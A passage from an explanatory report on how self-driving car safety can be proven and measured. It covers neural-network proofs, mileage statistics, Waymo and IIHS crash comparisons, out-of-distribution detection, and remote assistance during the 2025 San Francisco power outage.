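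Ghalan and colleagues also report failures between the test cases. For the main-road network trained in clear weather, the calculated drift reached 37% of the limit in low sun at full strength, but 187% at a strength of 0.6. In fog, it reached 69% at full strength and 101% at 0.41. They argue that this explains why the car left its lane in both conditions. The explanation is incomplete, because those laps used full strength, where the calculated drift was within the limit. They haven't yet driven the car at intermediate strengths.

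The proof is narrow in several ways:

- It covers one camera and steering alone, at a constant 20 mph. It excludes rain, and the main-road results exclude the intersections.
- It covers images about 14 m apart along the route, and nothing in between.
- A blend of a clear and a foggy image is not the same as thin fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones.
- Averaging over the route lets an error to the left on one stretch cancel an error to the right on another.
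- It measures drift from the network's own steering in clear weather, which may already be wrong. One network that passed the proof came to the very edge of its lane in low sun.

The largest of the four networks had about 102,000 neurons of the relevant type, and the calculation requires more computation as networks grow. The method can still find weaknesses at fog strengths that no test team would think to try. Ghalan and colleagues fairly describe it as a complement to simulation.

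### What no proof covers

Every proof starts from a specification, which describes the road, the car and the required behaviour in mathematical terms. The proof shows that the conclusion follows from this description, but it can't show that the description fits the real road. For example, a proof that assumes a fallen load slides no more than 100 m doesn't apply to a wheel that rolls further, and one that assumes the road allows braking of at least 4 m/s² doesn't apply to ice.

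The required behaviour can be wrong too. Suppose Waymo's engineers had required a car to slow down when it detects deep water ahead, and had proved that the software always does this. The car in San Antonio would have met that requirement, because it slowed down before it drove into the flood.

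## What miles on the road can prove

Driving on public roads tests the whole car in real traffic, without a simulator or a mathematical model of the road. But dangerous events are rare, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before a clean record is strong evidence of safety.

### The rule of three

Suppose failures happen independently of each other, at a constant average rate of λ per mile. The number of failures in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of having none is e^(−λn). If a fleet has driven n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance:

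e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If a fleet drives 3 million miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most one per million miles. The earlier figure of about 300 faultless approaches for a 99% detection rate comes from almost the same calculation.

ISO 21448 uses this formula in an example about automatic emergency braking but doesn't prescribe a confidence level. The example uses 67%, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a research review funded by the car supplier Continental. At that level, a developer needs only about 1.1/λ miles, compared with 3/λ at 95% and 4.6/λ at 99%, so a claim based on test mileage means little without its confidence level.

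In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the probability of driving a mile without a death and C the required confidence, the number of miles needed is

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

With R = 1 − 0.0000000109 and C = 95%, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. The requirement grows quickly if anyone dies during the test:

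| Deaths the test allows | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 964 million |

The developer has to choose the row in advance. Suppose it plans for no deaths, but one occurs and it extends the test to 435 million miles. A fleet whose death rate is exactly at the limit would then have a 7.6% chance of passing the two-stage test, instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that chance. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

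Waymo's driverless cars have covered almost the distance in the first row. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March, and Waymo's Safety Impact website gives 271.3 million by the end of June. The cars drove about 50 million miles in that quarter, which would take RAND's hypothetical fleet more than two years. But Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not publish a separate death rate. RAND's benchmark also covers all US roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, so it is a poor match for robotaxis on city streets.

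### The mileage for one hazard

Suppose a car comes across dangerous debris in its lane once every 100,000 miles, and the developer wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of these encounters. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure, or 300 million miles. If the car fails once, the developer needs about 4,700 encounters in total.

| How often the car meets the hazard | Miles for 3,000 encounters | Time at 200 million miles a year |
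|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 miles | 30 million | 8 weeks |
| Once in 100,000 miles | 300 million | 18 months |
| Once in a million miles | 3 billion | 15 years |
| Once in 10 million miles | 30 billion | 150 years |

These times are for one hazard, although a fleet can collect encounters with many hazards at once. For them to apply to debris, all debris would have to count as one hazard. If tire treads, ladders and mattresses each need their own proof, encounters with one don't count towards the others.

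Encounters are harder to count than they appear in the table. If the software misses a tire tread and the car happens to straddle it, the log contains neither an encounter nor a failure. The recorded failure rate is then lower than the true rate, unless reviewers also check randomly saved clips.

### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate, but developers keep changing the software. At 200 million miles a year, a version that stays in use for two months covers about 33 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles alone could show only that the rate is below 9 deaths per 100 million miles, about eight times RAND's benchmark. Adding miles from earlier versions assumes that the new version is at least as safe. The release that made Waymo's cars pass school buses shows that it may not be. Waymo combines all its releases in its published crash rates. It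 argues that recent miles make up most of the total and that dividing the data would leave too few crashes to analyse.

The rate also changes in a new city, because the roads, weather and animals are different. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. None of the cities in its analysis has much snow, so its record provides almost no evidence about driving in snow.

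Failures across a fleet are also correlated. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that all the cars share the same software defects, and that floods, the switch to daylight saving time or Halloween costumes can affect many cars at the same time. The November storm in San Francisco stranded several Waymos at once.

Correlation reduces the amount of evidence in a given number of encounters. If m encounters share the same conditions and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, then N encounters are worth about

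N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose a fleet meets 3,000 flooded streets in 100 storms, 30 in each, with a correlation of 0.1. These are worth only about 770 independent encounters, so a clean record supports a failure rate below about 1 in 260 instead of 1 in 1,000. If all the cars in a storm succeed or fail together, the 3,000 encounters are worth only 100. Correlation also weakens the argument that a company can repair a defect after its first failure, because many cars may fail before the repair is ready.

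Road mileage can also understate risk when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very rare events cause much of the total harm. In an invented example, a fleet has one minor collision costing $5,000 every 100,000 miles and one disaster costing $100 million every 500 million miles. On average, the minor collisions cost 5 cents a mile and the disasters 20 cents. After 271 million miles, there is a 58% chance that no disaster has happened. In that case, the recorded cost is 5 cents a mile, a fifth of the true average, and a calculation based only on recorded losses would not reveal the missing 20 cents.

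The causes of failure can also have a heavy tail. Suppose the fleet fails once per million miles because of 100 defects, each causing a failure every 100 million miles. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would encounter about 93 of them, and repairing those would remove most of the risk. If the same failure rate came from a million defects, the fleet would encounter only about 271, and repairing them would reduce the rate by less than 0.03%. Koopman, Kane and Black conclude that fixing edge cases as they appear might not improve safety appreciably if there are enough of them. The overall failure rate is the same in both examples, so a developer can't use it to tell which situation applies.

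### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Measuring the rate of more common outcomes takes far fewer miles than measuring the rate of deaths. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is the company's own analysis, but it uses methods its researchers have published in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. The latest results cover the 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026.

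| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% (92–98%) |

The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation that treats the human benchmark as certain. The published percentages imply about 3 Waymo crashes in the first row, 183 in the second, 80 in the third and 13 in the last. The interval for serious injuries is wider than those for the more common outcomes because it is based on fewer crashes, but even its lower end is a large reduction.

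To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers took police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where its cars drive. They kept only passenger vehicles and excluded freeways. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because dense parts of a city usually have more crashes. They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's cars with the lower rate would make them look worse than they are.

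People don't report every crash to the police, so the researchers increased the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are missing. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, so the correction doesn't explain most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. The other outcomes in the table have no such correction.

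The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are yearly averages. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it reflects how people actually drive, which is worse than how a careful driver drives. The overall figure combines cities in proportion to mileage, according to Waymo's release notes (2025). The reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles.

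Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data don't count vehicles that weren't touched either. Even if the analysis covered freeways, it would exclude the crash in which a pickup truck fell from US 101 after a Waymo stopped in the lane.

The results by crash type are more useful for judging particular abilities. The second column is the number of injury crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

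| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% (90–100%) |
| Side contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% (69–91%) |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
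| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% (37–73%) |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92%) |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 85% (56–97%) |

Rear-end crashes show the smallest improvement, and they now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car can't easily prevent another driver from hitting it from behind, although needless braking makes such a crash more likely.

Waymo describes a study of insurance claims, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that covers about 25 million miles. It found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars don't explain the result. But the study covers claims by third parties, so it would not include a Waymo that hit a ladder or pothole and damaged only itself.

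### The study by the insurance institute

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint, uses a different method to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. IIHS, which US car insurers finance, funded the study. Its funding and analysis are independent of Waymo, but Waymo supplied its own mileage data, and Teoh and Kidd have written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers.

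The researchers began with 1,692 crash reports filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents involving several companies. They excluded those that were not on public roads, did not involve automated driving or were not really crashes, which left 736 with a usable description. For each, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymos with nobody at the wheel.

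Those Waymos had driven about 50 million miles, compared with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. Both totals exclude freeways. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. In this table, a ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (95% interval) |
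|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Crash with a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Was hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| One vehicle | 4 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Fixed object | 1 | 0.15 (0.02–1.09) |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall result is clear, but several rows have too few crashes to support a conclusion. The study can't show whether Waymo hit cyclists more or less often than human drivers did, or how the two compare in Austin, where Waymo had two crashes in 555,000 miles. That is 3% above the human rate, but Waymo's true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate.

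Nearly half of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, so fewer people could be injured. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those involving occupied ones. Teoh and colleagues also used their own judgement to decide whether a person would have reported each crash, based on short and often partly redacted descriptions. They tried to avoid favouring Waymo by counting every "maybe" as a yes.

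The choice of benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues gives a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles there, and Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. The IIHS figure doesn't correct for unreported crashes, and it includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. The IIHS study found that Waymo's cars had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds in San Francisco than human drivers. Because the two studies also count Waymo's crashes differently, it would be wrong to divide Waymo's rate from one study by the human rate from the other.

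The two studies agree, which is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on city streets. This evidence doesn't cover other companies' cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates.

### What the crash rates imply for debris, animals and potholes

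Neither study gives a separate result for debris, animals or road defects. Teoh and colleagues classified running over small debris as "not a crash" and excluded it. Waymo's main comparison counts only crashes in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed, and none of the 17 animal collisions listed earlier involved a reported injury. Excluding freeways also removes the roads where deer and debris are most dangerous, and every freeway merge.

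Waymo's results by crash type still provide some evidence. An impact with an object or an animal would probably count as a single-vehicle crash or fall under "all others". Together, these groups contain five Waymo injury crashes in 271 million miles, compared with 92 in the human benchmark. Waymo's collisions with objects and animals on city streets have therefore rarely injured anyone, though this doesn't show how well the cars detect them. A dangerous swerve or a needless stop could also cause a crash that is counted under another type.

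A self-driving car can have a low overall crash rate and still handle a rare hazard badly. Suppose debris causes 0.2% of human injury crashes, roughly its share of injured people in the national figures. Human drivers would then have about two such crashes over Waymo's mileage. If Waymo also has two now and that number rose tenfold to 20, its overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 80%. Evaluating debris separately would require Waymo to publish how often its cars meet it, how often they respond safely, and how often they hit it without hurting anyone.

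### Near misses and extreme values

Developers can try to estimate rare failures with fewer miles. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* examines ten ways to do so and concludes that all have serious gaps and none can fully replace road testing.

A developer can count near misses, which are much more common than crashes. A near miss could be a merge in which the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, or a stop less than 5 m short of debris. The developer can then detect a change in safety long before it appears in the crash rate. But the number of near misses per crash can differ between human drivers and software, or between two versions of the same software, so a fall in near misses doesn't prove an equal fall in crashes.

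Extreme value theory uses how close each near miss came to a collision, as well as how many there were. Engineers fit a curve to the closest calls and extend it to the point of contact. If the time to collision has already fallen below a threshold u, the probability that it falls all the way to zero is often modelled as

(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes how widely the close calls are spread, and ξ describes how quickly the tail of the curve falls off. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 close calls per million miles with a threshold of 1.5 seconds, σ is 0.3 seconds, and ξ is −0.1. The probability that a close call becomes a collision is then about 0.1%, so the fleet should have about one collision per million miles.

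The main objection is that the estimated collision rate depends heavily on the shape of the tail, where there are few data. With ξ = −0.15, the example gives one collision per 10 million miles. As ξ approaches 0, it gives almost seven per million, about 70 times as many. The fitted curve also can't represent failures that occur without earlier near misses. A car that brakes late for debris produces many near misses, but a car that never detects a black tire tread may hit it at full speed without having had any.

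The review describes studies in which Åsljung and colleagues applied the method to recordings of ordinary driving. Their estimates agreed with crash statistics and needed much less driving than the zero-failure test, but varied considerably depending on the measure of closeness they chose.

### Evidence from earlier versions

In a Bayesian estimate, the developer begins with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate is before the test. The test results then update it. A common choice for failure rates is the gamma distribution, with parameters a and b. After k failures in n miles, the parameters become a + k and b + n, and the average estimate of the rate is

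(a + k)/(b + n)

The prior therefore works like an earlier test of b miles. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 treats all rates as equally plausible, and a test without failures then gives an upper bound of 3/n, the same as in the rule of three. Another common prior, with a = 0.5, gives about 1.9/n. That would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to about 176 million, solely because this prior gives more weight to rates near zero.

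Prior evidence can justify a larger reduction in test miles. Suppose a developer has to show a rate below one failure per 100 million miles, which takes 300 million miles without prior evidence. If the previous version drove 200 million miles without a failure and those miles count in full, the new version needs 100 million more. If they count for half, it needs 200 million.

The main objection to estimates that include miles driven on earlier software is that there is no accepted method for deciding how much those miles should count. Even a small software change can alter how a car responds to a particular hazard. Engineers can support their choice with a regression test, but the test may omit a hazard that the update made worse. A cautious developer should publish three results, with the old miles counted in full, in part and not at all.

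### Splitting the risk by scenario

A developer can also calculate the risk of each scenario separately and add up the results. For each one, it multiplies how often the car meets the hazard by the probability that the car then fails:

failures per mile = encounters per mile × probability of failure per encounter

This saves miles only if testers measure the encounter rate and the failure rate per encounter in different places. In the debris example, one encounter in 100,000 miles and one failure in 1,000 encounters mean one failure in 100 million miles. If all the evidence comes from the road, the rule of three again requires 300 million miles.

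Suppose a fleet finds debris in its lane 100 times in 10 million miles. With 97.5% confidence, the true rate is at most one encounter in about 82,000 miles. The car then responds safely in all of 3,689 independent encounters on a track. With 97.5% confidence, it fails in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most one failure in 82 million miles. The combined confidence is at least 95%, because each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong. Proving the same limit on the road alone would take about 246 million miles.

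The same approach works well for needless braking. Suppose a developer's cars may cause at most one rear-end collision in 10 million miles, and one in 1,000 needless hard stops leads to such a collision. The cars can then make at most one needless hard stop in 10,000 miles. A test of 30,000 miles without a needless hard stop is enough to show this, whereas testing for collisions directly would take 30 million miles without one. But the one-in-1,000 rate has to be right for the traffic the cars drive in, and it will be too low if they tend to brake needlessly when another vehicle is close behind.

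The review describes a procedure by de Gelder and colleagues for assessing the whole car. Engineers list the scenarios in the operational design domain, estimate how many times each occurs per hour, simulate the car's response, and add up the expected failures. Importance sampling can reduce the number of simulated runs. Engineers can't always take the frequencies from human driving, because the car's behaviour can change how often a scenario occurs. For example, a car that waits longer on a ramp will face different gaps from a driver who merges at once.

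The main objection is that the sum includes only listed scenarios. Suppose 4% of hazardous events are of kinds nobody has listed, as in the earlier example of estimating unseen events. If the car fails in one in 1,000 listed events but in half of the unlisted ones, the unlisted events cause about 95% of all failures.

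## Recognising an unfamiliar situation while driving

No test plan covers events that nobody has listed, so the car itself has to detect them. This is hard because a neural network produces an output for every input, often with high confidence.

Suppose a network chooses between "free road" and "obstacle", and the logit for free road is higher by 2. Softmax then gives free road a probability of 88%. If an unfamiliar surface, such as shiny floodwater, activates the same features twice as strongly, the difference grows to about 4 and the probability to 98%. At four times the strength, the probability is 99.97%. The network's confidence rises even though the scene is less like its training data. Koopman writes that machine learning tends to be over-confident on edge cases, and that getting a system to recognise when it needs help is far from a solved problem.

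### What the car can check

Engineers can train several networks on the same data from different random starting values and compare their outputs. A wide spread suggests that the situation is unfamiliar. On ordinary asphalt, five networks might all put the probability of free road between 97% and 99%, with a standard deviation of less than 1 percentage point. On a flooded street, their outputs might be 95%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 10%, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. If all five outputs were 55%, the average would be the same as for the flood, but the agreement would suggest an unclear image more than an unfamiliar one.

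Five networks need about five times as much computing as one. If one chip runs them in turn and each takes 40 milliseconds, a car at 65 mph travels about 4.7 m between the first answer and the last. The method fails when all the networks make the same mistake. If their shared training data contain no mattresses, all five may assign a 99% probability that a mattress is road, so they barely disagree.

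A second network is unnecessary if the software measures how far an image lies from the training data. It takes the features z₁, z₂ and so on that the network has already calculated, and compares each with its mean μ and standard deviation σ in the training data. If the features vary independently, the squared distance is

D² = ((z₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((z₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + …

Calculating the distance takes little extra computing, but engineers have to do it separately for each cluster of data. If half the data come from dry roads and half from wet ones, a single mean lies between the two, and a damp road that resembles neither would look typical. The distance is also useless if the network has never learned a feature that separates the new situation from a familiar one. For example, a deep flood and a shallow puddle may produce nearly the same numbers. A harmless change, such as a new advertisement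 on a bus, may also set off the alarm.

Sensors can also contradict each other. If two of them measure distances d₁ and d₂, with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the software can calculate

r = |d₁ − d₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

For the hopping kangaroo described earlier, the camera estimated a distance of 45 m when the true distance was 30 m. With typical errors of 3 m for the camera and 10 cm for a lidar, r is 5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, chance produces a value above 4 about once in 16,000 comparisons. The check takes little computation, but the car needs a second sensor and precise alignment. The check also can't detect a tyre tread that both sensors miss, and spray can make the sensors disagree when there is no hazard.

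The last check compares current conditions with the operational design domain. The car looks up its position and the type of road, measures rain, and estimates visibility from how far away it can detect signs and walls that are on its map. The check needs little computing but depends on accurate maps and correct limits. Grip is harder to check because the car can estimate it only while the tyres are accelerating, braking or turning, and only for road it has already reached. Two earlier cases show how such checks fail. A routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway for which it was not qualified, and Tesla's visibility software warned too late or not at all in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

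### False alarms and missed ones

Error rates in driving studies from 2026 are still high, as the results for debris showed. At a setting that catches 95% of unusual points, the lidar method of Zhang and colleagues wrongly flags about a tenth of normal points, and a camera method can flag most normal pixels in images unlike its training data. These figures are for single images and scans. A car can combine many images and scans, so its error rate per mile may be much lower, but the published figures are not enough to calculate it.

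Real hazards are so rare that even a far better monitor would mostly give false alarms. If it gave one false alarm every 100 miles and the car met a dangerous unfamiliar situation once in 10,000 miles, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. A car that stopped for every alarm would itself be a hazard, so it has to respond gently at first and more strongly as the evidence grows.

### From slowing down to pulling over

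Easing off the accelerator is a suitable response to a weak alarm. Slowing from 65 to 45 mph cuts the stopping distance on a wet road from 120 to 61 m and gives the sensors more time. On a freeway, however, a driver 100 m behind who stays at 65 mph will catch up in 11 seconds, or in less than 6 seconds if the car slows to 25 mph.

The car can also give itself more room by leaving a longer gap ahead, though other drivers may fill it, or by moving sideways within its lane. Moving away from an unknown object on the right brings the car closer to whatever is on the left, and the perception software that could not identify the object also has to determine whether a motorcyclist is there.

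Asking a person for help does no harm as long as the car keeps driving safely in the meantime, but it becomes dangerous if the car delays a decision to wait for an answer. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, described the sensible requirement that a lack of response should not affect the truck's safety, and said the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

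Stopping in the lane is often the best choice on a quiet street, where other drivers can see the car and go around it. On a freeway it can be deadly. Suppose a driver at 65 mph on a wet road comes around a bend, sees the stopped car 100 m ahead and takes 1.5 seconds to start braking. With the deceleration of 4 m/s² assumed earlier, the driver hits it at about 44 mph. A stopped car can also block an ambulance.

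Pulling over removes the car from traffic, but it may have to cross a lane while its perception is unreliable, and the shoulder may be full or missing. Moving can also be worse than staying put. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman describes a Cruise robotaxi that began to pull over with a pedestrian trapped underneath and dragged her. The car had alerted its remote centre to the crash but did not wait for a response, because its software had misjudged the crash. Koopman notes in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that the movement was meant to improve safety after the crash.

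Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from a person. Waymo therefore needs to show that its cars recognise when somebody may be underneath. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car that collided with a student in Santa Monica stayed in its lane at first, and a remote agent called 911 and later directed it to the kerb. The student walked away, so the collision doesn't show what the car would do with a person under it.

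### Debris at 65 mph and a blocked street

A remote answer is useful only if it arrives before the car's last chance to act safely. If D is the distance at which the car detects a hazard, d its stopping distance, v its speed, L the one-way delay of the link and h the time the person needs, the condition for a hazard ahead is

(D − d)/v > 2L + h

A car travelling at 65 mph on a wet road has 2.75 seconds to start responding if it detects debris 200 m away. A remote operator would have less than 2.5 seconds to receive the request, identify a dark shape and answer, because the link adds a delay of 150 milliseconds each way. Koopman estimates that understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds or longer. Detecting the debris at 500 m would still leave only about 13 seconds. The car therefore has to deal with the debris without remote help, and Waymo agrees that remote requests are not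 designed to avoid collisions.

If a fallen tree blocks the street, the car can stop and wait while a remote agent looks at the scene and suggests a way around it. An agent could have helped in the same way at the flooded road in San Antonio, but only if the car had stopped before the water. Remote assistance depends on the car reaching a safe place to wait, and even there it can't wait indefinitely if a fire engine needs to pass.

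### The operators' account

Operators describe remote staff as advisers. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents do not monitor cars continuously, but answer specific requests from a car, which may use or reject the answers. Waymo said earlier (2024) that the car keeps making decisions while it waits and resolves the vast majority of such situations without help. A verifier should also check the situations resolved without help, because a car that stops waiting for an answer may have resolved its doubt wrongly.

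In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Half of its agents work in the Philippines. Waymo says the average request takes "a matter of seconds" from question to answer. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. These percentages do not show how much the total number of remote interactions fell.

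In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that none of seven companies would disclose how often their cars receive help. The next table combines the delays in that report with the powers described in the companies' letters. A dash means the report gives no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst delay | Can remote staff move the car directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
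| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | No |
| Waymo | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | – | Can prompt it forward at 2 mph to clear a fast lane |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – | No |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms | No |
| Tesla | – | – | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Aurora | – | – | No |

The Senate report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 m in that time. When an agent is advising a stationary car, the delay matters much less than the time the agent needs to understand the scene. The report is right that no federal standard limits either, but most of the figures it compares are link delays, which leave out the agent's time, the slowest part of the process.

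### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman argues that remote staff are part of the driving system because the car relies on them for decisions it can't make alone. The safety of the car and staff together then depends on four conditions that a developer can test.

A self-driving car has to detect when it needs help. A log of its help requests omits the situations in which it should have requested help but drove on, so reviewers must also count these, using randomly chosen recordings and tests with staged hazards.

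The agent may need more than a live view to understand the scene. Koopman gives the examples of a "road closed" sign the car passed a quarter of a mile back and something under its tyres. A developer could show trained agents the same recorded events with and without the preceding 30 seconds and compare how often they choose the right answer.

Remote operators also need enough time and authority to solve the problem. San Francisco's fire department says they sometimes cannot move a stalled car, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo has a tool for moving a stalled car at 2 mph, but it had never been used outside training by February 2026. At that speed, a car takes 22 seconds to move 20 m. In a lane carrying 1,500 vehicles an hour, about nine would arrive in that time. A test should therefore measure the time from the request for help until the car is out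 of danger, and report the slowest cases as well as the average.

Mistakes by the remote staff who advise the car have to be rare, because the car often can't correct them. In a video that Waymo describes, a car delays a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist is about to enter its path. Sensors can check that kind of advice, but they can't easily check the answer to a question that the car sent because its own software was uncertain. This was the problem in Austin, where an agent wrongly answered that the school bus's signals were not active. Markey's office asks whether that agent had a US driving licence, but the NTSB places the agent in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff abroad doesn't explain the error.

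Waymo measures its agents' accuracy and handling time. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification until they retrain. The testing company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025. Waymo says the audit confirmed that it follows industry best practice, but has not published the agents' error rate. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent answers without a mistake. Developers can collect these answers by including recorded cases in the agents' training, especially rare and confusing cases, for which the correct answers are known.

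The process works only when all four conditions hold. In an invented example, the car requests help in 95% of the cases in which it should, the agent understands 98% of those requests, has enough time and authority in 98% of the remaining cases, and answers correctly in 99% of those. The whole process then works in about 90% of cases. Perfect agents would raise this only to 95%, because the car doesn't request help in the other 5%.

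### The San Francisco power outage

These percentages also depend on an agent being available. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that they could proceed, and waited for the answer.

According to a regulatory filing by Waymo (2026), the first signals failed by noon without causing notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above usual and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help.

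Some accounts count each of these stops as a separate car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice the number in the area. Waymo also says that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, people had to retrieve the cars, including some that were parked out of the way.

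Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every two-minute stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no such stop. The cars could therefore usually handle a dark signal, but the system could not handle so many doubtful cases at once.

A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose 70 agents can each answer two requests a minute, or 140 in total, and the fleet sends 160 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes more than two minutes to reach an agent. Apart from the 70 agents, these numbers are invented, and a real queue would eventually grow more slowly because waiting cars send fewer new requests. But waiting cars also block traffic, which can make other cars request help.

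SFCTA reports that stopped Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, according to KQED. From July 2026, a state law requires operators to let emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful, but the two are closely connected, because whether the cars got stuck depended on both the software's threshold for requesting confirmation and the number of agents available to respond. Waymo had introduced these requests when its service was small. Two months before the outage, MITRE (2025), a US research organisation, had recommended staffing ratios that adapt to changing conditions and prevent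 overload. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that the outage shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and can mark a whole region as having a power cut. Product manager Chinmay Jain said cars there would not need to send these requests (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should greatly reduce the number of requests, but it also removes a human check. If one signal in the region still works and glare hides its red light, a car might treat it as dark and drive on after stopping. Waymo should test that case before relying on the change.

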